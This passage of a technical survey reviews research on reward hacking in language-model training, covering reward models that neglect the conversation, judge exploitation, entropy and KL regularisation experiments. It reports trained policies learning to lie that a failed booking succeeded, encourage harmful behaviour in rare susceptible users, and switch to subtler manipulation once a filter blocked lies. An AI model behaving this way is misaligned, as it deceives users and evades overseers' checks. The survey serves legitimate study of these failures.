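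Baldo and colleagues tried to prevent the exploits by training the reward model to recognize them. They made about 15,000 new training pairs, each with a preferred reply free of the listed habits and a rejected reply with at least one, and trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so. When a policy was trained on the new model, its MindEval score rose and fell as before, with mostly different exploits. The new model's accuracy on held-out pairs was 78.6%, against 78.5% for the old one, so the extra data changed which mistakes a policy could exploit without making mistakes noticeably rarer.

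### A judge that can see the real reply

The judge in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment had an advantage over an ordinary reward model because it was given the real reply. It awarded the generated reply up to one point for similarity of meaning and up to one for completeness, meaning how much of the real reply's information it contained. The judge and the policy both started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model.

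A completeness score rewards long replies if extra material isn't penalized. Suppose a person is equally likely to accept, decline or postpone an invitation. A policy that picks one answer matches the real reply a third of the time, while one that puts all three in parentheses always includes it. People don't talk that way, so the similarity score should be lower for such a reply, but the small judge evidently did not lower it enough. By the end of training, the average reward reached about 1.8 out of 2 for the policy that reasoned first and 1.4 for the one that did not.

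Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler exploits with filters and added a length-based reward, but the policy then found others, which they do not describe. The exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Cost and rate limits kept them from using it as the training judge, so they trained the policy only against the small one. A policy trained against the stronger judge might have found weaknesses particular to that judge.

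The researchers' checks before training gave little warning that the policy would exploit the small judge. On 50 examples, Claude's scores for similarity and completeness each had a correlation above 0.5 with human scores, and on 100 examples the small judge's scores had a correlation above 0.5 with Claude's. But the checks covered only replies the researchers had at the time, and training then moved the policy towards replies that the small judge overrated, which such samples would contain only by chance.

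Human evaluation gave the clearest evidence of failure. Two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones in a blind test. The starting model's replies won 36.5% of the time, while neither policy trained on the judge's reward won any comparisons. When the researchers instead trained the same model to reason in ways that made the real replies more probable, its win rate was 49.75%, close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation. The model was therefore capable of the task, and training on the judge's reward had made it perform worse.

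*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a later study, suggests that part of the problem is scoring similarity at all. It reports that a similarity reward helps a model cover more of the real reply's content, but does not necessarily make its replies harder to tell from a person's. It recommends directly rewarding replies that are hard to tell from a person's.

### Why reward models can neglect the conversation

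A policy benefits most from a stock opening such as "Okay" if the opening raises the score in every conversation, which is likely when the reward model bases its score mainly on the reply. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the conversation matters to a reward model built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it pairs of replies and deleted progressively more of the conversation, starting from the beginning.

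| Share of the conversation deleted | 0% | 50% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at picking the preferred reply | 72.0% | 71.9% | 68.5% | 61.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model kept most of its advantage over chance when 90% of the conversation was removed. The test somewhat overstates how much the model ignores the conversation, because the last tenth often contains the user's latest question, and Dou and colleagues found that relevant information tends to come near the end. They also edited conversations by hand so that a good reply no longer fitted, and the reward stayed high. This is more direct evidence that the model ignores context, though it comes from a few chosen cases.

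A reward model of this kind computes its score from the last token it reads, so that token's attention determines what directly affects the score. Across the layers, 60% to 89% of that attention went to markers for the start and end of text, and only 5% to 22% went to the conversation. Attention weights can be misleading, as the previous section explained, but here the deletion test supports the same conclusion.

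Dou and colleagues' remedy, AttnRM, changes how the reward model trains. A language model first marks the parts of each conversation that matter for judging the reply. Training then maximises

preference objective + β × Z − γ × J

where Z is the average attention score on the marked tokens, J is the standard deviation of those scores, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2. Z and J are averaged over the two replies in a pair. The J term is there because the model could otherwise raise Z by fixing on a few tokens, the same weakness as in the CAGSR coverage term. A lower J makes attention more even across the marked tokens and so raises its attention entropy, the only kind of entropy at issue in this section.

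On preference data unlike the training data, AttnRM raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 60.7%. The researchers also trained policies on both reward models and compared their replies. For helpfulness, the AttnRM policy won 38% of comparisons, lost 22% and tied the rest. For summaries, where the source text matters more, it won 62% and lost 29%.

In *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation*, Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) call the problem "attention hacking" and trace it to the design of reward models. The first cause they name is causal attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The second is that the model scores the preferred and rejected replies separately, so it never compares their words directly.

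The first explanation is incomplete because the last token can attend to the entire conversation, even though causal attention stops each token from attending to later ones. Causal attention may make it easier for the model to learn to neglect early tokens, since it processes them without access to the reply, but it does not force the model to ignore them.

Zang and colleagues' remedy uses a smaller teacher model that reads both replies together and can attend in both directions. They train the reward model to reproduce the teacher's attention patterns, then discard the teacher, so scoring a reply takes no more computation than before. The reward model's average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 66.5% to 69.9%. A policy trained with the new reward model won 60.7% of non-tied helpfulness comparisons against one trained with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4o judged those comparisons, so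 the evidence that the new reward model is better depends partly on another learned judge.

The word "hacking" also overstates the evidence. Both studies show that reward models misjudge replies when their attention is poorly placed, and that better attention makes them somewhat more accurate. Neither accuracy test shows whether a policy would still find errors to exploit. The improved reward models still misranked 30% to 39% of unfamiliar pairs, and the retraining experiment by Baldo and colleagues shows that a policy can readily move from one set of mistakes to another.

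### Approval from simulated users

When the reward is a user's approval rather than a judge's score, the policy is talking to the person who gives the reward, so it can adapt to that person and change what they believe. Williams and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this with simulated users. They started from the safety-trained model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, collected the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trained on them, and repeated the process with the updated model.

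The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In the first, a user wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the policy learned to encourage it. In the second, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the third, users expressed political opinions, and the policy learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion. In the fourth, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the policy learned to give advice that left out the risks. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and the researchers saw similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

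In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour. In the more realistic test, only some users were susceptible. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while other users made their own decisions. Even when susceptible users made up just 2% of the population, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and behaved properly with the rest. The same thing happened when the two groups' backgrounds differed in ways other than gullibility.

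Training on user feedback can teach a policy to harm susceptible users even when they are rare. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give +1 to a harmful reply and −1 to a sensible one, while everyone else does the opposite. A policy that is always sensible averages a reward of 0.96, and one that is harmful only to the susceptible users averages 1. The overall gain is only 0.04, but it comes entirely from conversations that the policy can recognise, and in those conversations these users always rate the harmful reply higher.

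The behaviour is harder to detect when few users are susceptible. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed little change even when all users had been susceptible. When only 2% were, the tests showed no difference from the starting model. The test questions did not contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking task it changed the exploit. The policy stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of making one, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter detected this kind of discouragement less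 reliably than lies.

No real people took part, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users behave like the susceptible simulated ones. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback misled human annotators, although in lower-stakes tasks. The GPT-4o incident, discussed later, involved real users.

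*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied models optimised to compete for simulated audiences. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less so. Simulated users became highly agreeable in their first response and more so afterwards, whereas real users changed only slightly. Simulated approval may therefore be easier to win than real approval, and manipulation rates in simulation are not estimates of the rates among real users.

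### Exploits that pay off turns later

In the advice conversations that Williams and colleagues studied, the policy first advised a user who was considering something harmful, and the user then acted. Users who chose the harmful act had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the reward for bad advice could come after the advice.

Suppose honest advice earns 0.6 now and 0.6 on the next turn, while a nudge towards the harmful act earns 0.5 and then 0.9. Rewarding only the current turn favours the honest advice, but rewarding the sum of both turns favours the nudge, by 1.4 to 1.2. Counting later rewards can encourage a model to ask good questions, but here it also encourages manipulation.

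Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with conversations of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training. The result is weak evidence of how models would behave under a better training method.

Longer training conversations did not remove the simpler exploits either. In Baldo and colleagues' multi-turn counselling run, the policy again learned to stack questions and offer two options. A reward model that makes little use of the conversation would probably miss repetition across replies, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

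### Simulated users who say too much

In multi-turn training, a simulated user's mistakes become part of the task. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) examined this by having seven models play the user in 375 customer-service tasks, with GPT-5.5 always as the assistant. The simulated users had instructions to wait until the assistant asked for information.

The users' most common failure was disclosing information too early, with 480 cases. One user opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." Early disclosure barely affected the task reward. The assistant's success rate was on average 4 percentage points lower in conversations with early disclosure, compared with 52 points lower when the user strayed from the goal of the task. Among successful conversations, those with early disclosure had 1.06 fewer tool calls and 0.26 fewer questions from the assistant.

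Jain and Sandhu trained no policy, so the effect on training is an inference. The reward does not favour asking less, but asking no longer increases it. If every conversation in a GRPO group succeeds, each has an advantage of zero, whether or not the assistant asked for the customer's number. Even a small length penalty would then favour the conversations without questions. A policy trained this way could do well in simulation and fail with real customers who wait for the assistant to ask.

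The choice of simulated user also changed the assistant's average success rate, from 64% with one model to 80% with another. A higher success rate did not mean that the simulated user followed its instructions more faithfully. On the telecom tasks, the assistant succeeded 94.7% of the time with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the user, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%. A language model both wrote and applied the criteria for judging whether users followed their instructions, and one person did only a small manual check.

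Simulated users can also exploit proxy rewards during training. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) rewards a simulator for how completely it follows its assigned task and warns that this coverage score is easy to exploit. A simulator could, for example, raise its score by stating the whole task in its first message, which is another case of early disclosure. The method adds a naturalness score from a small classifier trained on real and simulated messages, because the researchers consider language-model judges ill-suited to scoring naturalness. It also sets the total reward to zero if the conversation fails a basic quality check, so a high coverage score cannot make up for a broken conversation.

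*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards simulators for staying in character and reports far fewer inconsistencies, but the reward comes from a language-model judge. The qualities a simulator needs also don't always improve together. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), simulators learned to form a hidden opinion of the assistant before answering. Those trained to form only a numerical rating gave the most accurate feedback but were the least realistic. Adding verbal thoughts and reactions made them more realistic but their feedback somewhat less accurate.

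## Experiments that test entropy regularisation

The counselling policy that opened about 60% of its replies with "Okay" lost variety as it exploited its reward, so rewarding variety might help. In theory, though, an entropy bonus alone never makes an exploit less likely than an honest reply with a lower proxy reward. Experiments have tested whether more entropy helps in practice, but on summaries, single replies, product recommendations, maths and code rather than multi-turn conversations. In this section, "entropy" means policy entropy.

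### An entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün ran the most direct test. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write short summaries, which a learned reward model scored. Some runs had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, and others replaced it with the length-normalised entropy bonus, at six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini then compared the summaries with reference summaries, and these comparisons were not used in training.

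The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

| Model | Bonus, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Bonus, rate 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Bonus, rate 5 × 10⁻⁸ | KL penalty, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Overoptimised | Stable | Not run | Stable |
| 2.8B | Overoptimised | Overoptimised | Overoptimised | Stable |
| 6.9B | Overoptimised | Stable | Not run | Stable |

At the highest learning rate, every model overoptimised regardless of the entropy coefficient. The 2.8B model still overoptimised at a rate twenty times lower, and its summaries were never better than those of the model it started from. The 1B model did improve at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷, but it improved about as much with an entropy coefficient of zero, so the improvement is better attributed to the small updates than to the entropy bonus.

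A developer who watched only for falling entropy would have missed the failures, because the entropy bonus shrank over training in the stable runs and grew in the overoptimised ones. Random sampling at test time doesn't explain the poor summaries, because the evaluation always took the policy's most probable next word.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how the KL penalty and the entropy bonus respond when the policy drifts. The KL penalty grows with distance from the reference policy and pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus grows whenever the policy gives its own replies lower probability, so it rewards that kind of drift and pulls the policy only towards the uniform distribution.

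Measurements of how far the policy moved between consecutive updates support this account. The movement stayed bounded in the KL runs but kept increasing in the entropy runs. Tightening PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 didn't stop the increase at 2.8B, which suggests that the objective caused it rather than the step size the optimiser allowed.

The KL penalty was also much stronger than the entropy bonus, which complicates the comparison. The penalty is summed over tokens, so in a 50-token summary a divergence of 1 nat per token reduces the reward by 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 points. The bonus is divided by length, so a rise in entropy of 1 nat per token adds only 0.01 to 0.5 points. A larger bonus might have changed the results, but the theory predicts that it would mainly have added junk.

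### Flipping the sign

If entropy contributed to the failures, rewarding low entropy might prevent them. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by changing the sign of the term, so that the policy earned more for summaries it considered likely:

r(y) + (β/|y|) × ln π(y)

The change worked at 1B. Training stayed stable with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 at the learning rate where every run with the ordinary bonus had failed, and at 0.05 the summaries were about as good as those from the KL runs. A coefficient of 0.01 was too weak to restrain the policy, and coefficients of 0.2 or more stalled its progress.

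One possible reason is that the flipped term acts as a rough substitute for a reference policy. Early in training, the replies that are likely under the policy are mostly those that were likely under the original model, so rewarding them keeps the policy near its starting point. The substitute gets worse as the policy changes, because an exploit that has become common is also a likely reply and receives the same reward.

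At 2.8B, no coefficient produced a stable improvement. Coefficients below 0.05 stalled learning and those of 0.1 or more eventually led to overoptimisation, the reverse of the order at 1B. This is strange because a larger coefficient should restrain the model more. At a coefficient of 0.01, the two versions of the reward also differ by only 0.02 points per nat of average surprise per token, yet the 2.8B model overoptimised with one and stalled with the other. Every configuration ran with a single random seed, so chance could account for much of this, as well as for the odd finding that the middle-sized model was the least stable.

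The evidence against the bonus comes from the training measurements, which show the growing drift, as well as from the verdicts of a language model judge. None of the tasks involved conversation. Çağatan and Akgün tried to add Anthropic-HH, a dataset of preferences between assistant replies, but gave up when they could not get an ordinary DPO baseline to work on it. The lack of a pull towards a reference follows from the formula, so it should apply to dialogue too. The safe learning rates probably won't carry over, since they differed even between models of the same family on the same task.

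### Weighted entropy in offline training

The best results for an entropy-based method come from offline training on recorded preferences. Rashidinejad and Tian start from weighted entropy, which gives each reply its own weight w(y):

H_w = −(the sum over all replies of w(y) × π(y) × ln π(y))

The recommended weight is 1/|y|, the inverse of the reply's length. With this weight, weighted entropy equals the policy's average surprise per token, the same bonus that failed in the online summarisation runs. Any advantage must therefore come from how the weighted entropy is used.

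The POWER method assumes that an adversary picks the least favourable reward that still fits the recorded preferences. The policy maximises that reward plus weighted entropy. This reduces to a single training objective with two main parts. The first raises the per-token log-probability of each preferred reply relative to the rejected one, as SimPO does, but with a margin that depends on the lengths of the two replies. The second is a supervised term with weight η that directly raises the log-probability of preferred replies.

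The supervised term provides the protection in their hardest example, the three-reply case in which a poor reply wins a rare comparison by luck. They prove that POWER finds the best available policy there for any positive entropy weight, provided that

η > (2 + e) / (N − (2 + e))

where N is the number of comparisons and e is about 2.718. With 100 comparisons, η has to exceed about 0.05. SimPO, which has no supervised term, fails there.

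POWER doesn't solve the opposite problem, in which a good reply loses a rare comparison by luck and training lowers its probability, which the starting model had set correctly. Rashidinejad and Tian add dynamic labels to address this. Ordinary training treats each recorded preference as a fixed target. With dynamic labels, the target moves at every step towards the value at which that pair would stop changing the policy. A common pair changes the policy before its target has moved far, while a rare pair's target moves first, so the policy stays near its starting point for that pair.

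The experiments tested the combination, POWER-DL, on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark. The base models had only basic instruction training, and the instruct models were Meta's finished versions.

| Data and starting model | Before training | DPO | DPO with supervised term | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
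|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 8.0% | 18.5% | 18.3% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 33.4% | 40.9% | 39.9% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, base | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.1% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 33.4% | 44.2% | 46.0% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL scores highest in every row. It also maintained or improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while DPO and SimPO sometimes became much less accurate. These gains are on tasks closer to an assistant's work than summarisation is.

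The table provides weaker evidence about entropy. Dynamic labels, which are not a form of entropy regularisation, account for 2.0 to 3.6 points of the lead. SimPO and POWER share the part that comes from the entropy objective, so the gap between them reflects the margin and the supervised term. Comparing SimPO with DPO comes closer to testing entropy against a KL penalty, and SimPO does better in three of the four rows. But SimPO also normalises for length, which could explain the difference on its own.

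Rashidinejad and Tian study errors that arise by chance where the data is sparse. A reward model's bias towards "Okay" could instead come from a pattern that recurs in thousands of pairs, and dynamic labels would encode that pattern as reliable.

Offline training doesn't prevent overoptimisation by itself, either. When Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1B Pythia model with SimPO, it overoptimised at every margin they tried with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, but did well at 2 × 10⁻⁷. They suggest that SimPO usually succeeds because the recorded replies constrain the policy and the fixed margin partly replaces a reference policy.

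### An entropy reward alongside a KL penalty

*Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information* (2024) reports that an entropy reward did help against a visible exploit. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues trained small text generators to explain why a system had predicted a particular rating for a restaurant. The proxy reward estimated how much information the explanation carried about that rating. BLEU-1, in the table, measures single-word overlap with real user reviews.

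| Reward | Information about the rating | Sentiment matches the rating | BLEU-1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.31 | 51.6% | 10.9 | None given |
| Proxy only | 1.00 | 85.1% | 7.2 | "Food awesome food amazing amazing delicious delicious" |
| Proxy and KL penalty | 0.69 | 77.8% | 9.7 | "Amazing food" |
| Proxy, KL penalty and entropy | 0.94 | 81.8% | 12.9 | "The food is amazing and the service is top notch" |

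The policy trained on the proxy alone learned to overuse sentiment words. The KL penalty stopped this but made the explanations very short, because a short text can diverge less from the original model. Adding the entropy reward restored full sentences and recovered most of the proxy score.

The entropy reward probably worked by rewarding longer explanations. As printed, its formula adds −p ln p for each word in the explanation, where p is the probability the model gave that word. This amount is never negative and peaks at about 0.37, so a two-word explanation scores at most 0.74 and a ten-word one up to 3.7. A word with a probability of 1% adds only 0.05, although Zhao and colleagues say that the reward also favours less common words. A summed bonus is dangerous because a model can exploit it by writing more, but the extra length was useful here because it offset the KL penalty's bias towards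 short explanations. BLEU also penalises short texts, so part of the improvement in BLEU scores comes directly from length.

No run used the entropy reward without the KL penalty, so the experiment can't show that entropy alone would have prevented the exploit. The human evaluation, with 25 participants, gave encouraging results for the full method. Participants read explanations for two restaurants whose predicted ratings differed by one star. They preferred the higher-rated restaurant 67.6% of the time, compared with 31.4% when the explanations came from the model before reinforcement learning. They didn't compare versions of the method with and without the entropy reward.

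Zhao and colleagues used a form of adaptive entropy control in a second task, where the explanation had to discuss a given feature such as the sauce. Each of the three rewards is weighted according to the ratio of its value two steps ago to its value one step ago. At a sensitivity setting of 1, if the entropy reward halves while the other two hold steady, its weight rises from 1 to about 1.73 and theirs fall to 0.64. The benefit of the entropy reward depended on this weighting. BLEU-1 was 12.4 with adaptive weights. With fixed weights, the entropy reward fluctuated sharply and BLEU-1 was 8.1, slightly below the 8.5 for the KL penalty without entropy.

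The rule responds to change and has no target, so an entropy that is low but steady gets no extra weight. Because the KL term is negative, the rule also weakens it as divergence grows. If the divergence doubles, the ratio is one half, and the weight on the KL term drops to about 0.70 just as the policy is drifting faster. A controller for dialogue would need to treat penalties and rewards differently.

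### When low entropy is the reward

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model's own confidence as the only reward. The idea is that a model tends to be more certain when it is right, so it could be trained without tests or human labels. They mention the first CAGSR paper among related methods because it also derives a reward from the model's internal signals.

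They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems with four such rewards. One was the negative of the average token entropy, and another was the per-token log-probability of the reply, the same quantity as in the flipped-sign experiment but here without a reward model. The other two measured how far the next-word distribution was from uniform and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens.

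Accuracy improved at first. With the token-entropy reward, the model reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, after 30 steps. With ordinary GRPO, which used real software tests as the reward, it took 100 steps to reach 15.4%. Then the confidence rewards kept rising while accuracy stagnated or fell, and the solutions became either very short or very long. The table shows the final state of each run with sixteen solutions per problem, with and without a KL penalty (coefficient 0.005). Solutions were about 7,300 tokens long at the start of training, and the limit was 8,192.

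| Reward | Length, no KL penalty | Accuracy | Length, KL penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform | 607 | 9.3% | 1,460 | 13.0% |
| Low token entropy | 8,100 | 13.9% | 1,038 | 12.7% |
| Log-probability of the reply | 8,000 | 13.9% | 1,170 | 14.2% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 8,180 | 13.3% | 1,170 | 14.1% |

Very short and very long solutions can both lower the average entropy per token. A short solution leaves out the uncertain reasoning, while a very long one can dilute it with predictable text. For example, if 1,000 tokens average 0.5 nats and the model adds 7,000 repeated tokens at 0.005 nats each, the average falls to about 0.07. For the three rewards that had led to maximum length, using eight or twelve solutions per problem instead of sixteen was enough to switch the exploit to short solutions.

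The KL penalty also changed solution length. For the three rewards whose runs had reached maximum length without the penalty, the penalised policy wrote short solutions. Its final accuracy was slightly higher for two of those rewards and lower for the third. The apparent gain in the first row is hard to interpret because Jin and colleagues measured the penalised run at step 80 and the unpenalised run at step 200. The lengths are also uncertain. The main text reports that all four rewards had shortened solutions to between 731 and 1,049 tokens by step 100, but the appendix reports that solutions grew longer under three of them.

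For all four rewards, runs with more random sampling (a temperature of 1.2) ended with lower accuracy than runs at 0.8. Confidence also stopped being a good guide to correctness. Training on the distance from uniform made the model more certain of both its right and wrong solutions, and narrowed the difference in confidence between them that the reward depended on.

Qwen3-4B, a larger model, was an exception. Trained with the distance-from-uniform reward, it scored 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% for GRPO with real tests, and it kept its lead until training ended at step 105. On a newer version, the two methods were level. A confident model that is usually right can apparently learn from its own confidence for some time.

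Rewarding low entropy is less promising in conversation. A programming problem has a correct solution, and a model's confidence may indicate whether it has found it, but the most predictable reply in a conversation is often a stock phrase. "Okay, tell me more" would score well after almost any message. The results are good evidence against rewarding low entropy by itself, but they don't imply that rewarding high entropy is safe, as the summarisation runs show.

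### Exploration and the collapse of entropy

Another reason to preserve entropy is that training can reinforce only the replies a policy produces. When entropy collapses, the samples in a group become nearly identical, so their advantages approach zero and learning stops.

Slightly higher entropy can make a policy much more likely to find a useful reply. If the reply has a probability of 1%, a group of sixteen samples includes it about 15% of the time, and at 5% this rises to about 56%. Higher entropy also makes exploits more likely to be found, and training then reinforces whichever reply gets the higher reward. When software tests check every answer, extra exploration mostly helps. When a learned judge overrates some replies, extra exploration also helps the policy find them. A gain in maths or code from higher entropy is therefore evidence that it improves exploration, but doesn't show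 that it reduces exploitation.

Jin and colleagues tested how well a policy recovers after a collapse. They took models trained on the distance-from-uniform reward and trained them for 40 more steps with real software tests. Accuracy reached 15.1% when they started from step 50, before the collapse, about the same as when they trained with tests from the beginning. Accuracy reached only 12.0% when they started from step 105, by which point entropy had fallen from 1.06 to 0.14.

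However, low entropy alone doesn't explain the poor recovery. A model trained on the token-entropy reward had an entropy of about 0.13 at step 105 and recovered to 14.8%. The collapsed models had also lost much of their extended reasoning, and they may have lost different amounts of skill that entropy doesn't measure.

Good training also did not always keep entropy high. GRPO with real tests held it at about 0.92 with no entropy term and no KL penalty. When the researchers made three passes over each batch and changed a clipping setting, entropy fell to 0.66 but accuracy rose to 17.7%, the best result for this model in their comparison of training passes. Some loss of entropy is expected during learning, since a policy that has found good answers should produce them more often.

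Adaptive entropy control raises the entropy bonus when entropy falls below a target and lowers it when entropy recovers. This can keep samples varied, but it doesn't control which replies the policy varies between. For example, a policy has an entropy of 0.693 nats whether it splits evenly between two honest answers or between two forms of flattery.

Randomness does more harm in multi-turn training. If every reply has a 5% chance of taking the conversation somewhere unhelpful, a ten-turn conversation has about a 40% chance of at least one such reply. The policy also has more chances to discover exploits that increase reward turns later. A fixed entropy target for every turn would not account for the difference between an opening question, which can take many forms, and a confirmation that a booking failed, which should not.

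### Low-entropy starting models

Even if an entropy bonus doesn't prevent exploitation, a policy that begins with low entropy might be more vulnerable to it, as Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model offline with DPO at three values of β, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version online against the average score of three small reward models, using accuracy on GSM8K as the true measure.

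They propose that a large β lowers the entropy of the starting policy, that low entropy makes its replies less diverse, that the reward models disagree more about these less diverse replies, and that online training exploits the disagreement. Most of these steps can be checked against their measurements.

| Offline β | 0.310 | 1.000 | 2.379 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation score | 31.1 | 43.0 | 145.8 |
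| Disagreement among reward models | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.09 |

The first link is very weak. Entropy before online training was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three policies. As printed, the formula also measures the model's uncertainty about the words of the maths problem, not about its own answers. During online training, entropy rose by about 0.0025 for the most constrained policy and fell by about 0.004 for the least constrained. Differences this small seem unlikely to have more than quadrupled the exploitation score.

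The theory behind the link doesn't support it either. According to the proposition, entropy cannot rise as β rises, but the result in the appendix proof has the opposite sign. The proof also omits the reference policy's probabilities, and when they are included, entropy can move either way. In the earlier example with one honest reply, one exploit and a thousand junk strings, the best policy's entropy rises from about 0.17 nats at β = 0.1 to 0.41 at β = 0.2, then falls to 0.20 at β = 1.

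The later links have little more support. Sahoo and colleagues expected constrained policies to write replies unlike the reward models' training data, but the replies' distance from that data fell from about 0.175 at the lowest β to 0.163 at the highest. Disagreement rose with β, but mostly between the first two settings, whereas exploitation rose mostly between the last two.

The exploitation score also has problems. It divides proxy reward and accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the second result from the first, and adds up this gap only when it is positive. The gap was negative for most of training, so accuracy had grown proportionally more than the proxy. Sahoo and colleagues describe this as the proxy overestimating performance, which is the opposite of what their formula implies. The scores are also on scales too different to compare. For the lowest β, the gap reached −3 million,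 possibly because the starting batch had no correct answers. The formula would then divide by about 0.00000012, and a later accuracy of 36% would count as 3 million.

With only three settings, a perfect increasing order would occur by chance one time in six. Changing β also altered both the starting policy and the online KL penalty, whose coefficient was proportional to β. The most constrained starting model therefore trained under a heavier penalty, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would give every starting model the same online penalty, measure the entropy of its replies, and report the fall in accuracy directly. For dialogue, ratings from people or a stronger held-out judge would have to replace the accuracy score.

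## Experiments with reference policies, penalties and other constraints

In Çağatan and Akgün's summarisation runs, a KL penalty kept training stable, while an entropy bonus often failed to do so. Researchers have used KL penalties in dialogue training since at least 2019. They have also tried limiting which replies can earn a high reward, changing the reward as exploits appear, and restricting the parameter updates. In this section, "entropy" means policy entropy.

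### KL control with human raters

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on people's reactions to earlier chatbots. They had 14,232 recorded pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply, and the policy couldn't try out new replies during training. The reward included signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, long messages and laughter. It also gave the bot points for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to the user's message.

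Their baseline, Q-learning, estimates the future reward of each possible next word and favours the word with the highest estimate. Where data are scarce the estimates are noisy, so the highest is often an overestimate. KL control adds two terms for every word:

average of the sum over words of [r/c + ln p(word) − ln π(word)]

Here p is the reference policy, a model trained on ordinary dialogue. A larger c gives the reward less weight. The term ln p favours words to which the reference policy assigns high probability. Jaques and colleagues point out that the last term, −ln π, acts as an entropy bonus.

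The researchers put the bots online, where 90 paid raters talked to them for at least three turns each and scored them from 1 to 7.

| Training method | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no KL control | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 |
| Q-learning over words sampled from the reference | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 1.84 |
| Q-learning with KL control | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.38 |
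| Softer Q-learning with KL control | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 2.31 |
| The same, with an averaged reference | 2.60 | 3.47 | 3.00 | 2.49 |

Without KL control, the bot asked a question on every turn and always used all 30 allowed tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With KL control, the bots wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. The bot in the second row shows why variety is a poor goal by itself. Raters found it fairly diverse but gave it the lowest quality score, and Jaques and colleagues describe its replies as random.

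KL control also made an exploitable reward usable. A bot trained with KL control and rewarded only for asking questions had the second-highest total rating of eight bots trained on single rewards, behind the bot rewarded for positive sentiment.

The KL penalty prevented most of the damage from reinforcement learning. Users reacted more positively to the KL-controlled bots than to the reference model, but the bots' quality ratings were no better.

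### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows with training. Human ratings would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, then trained a policy against each proxy.

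The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning was

gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 20 nats and returns to its starting value at about 148. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so their peaks came later and were higher. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

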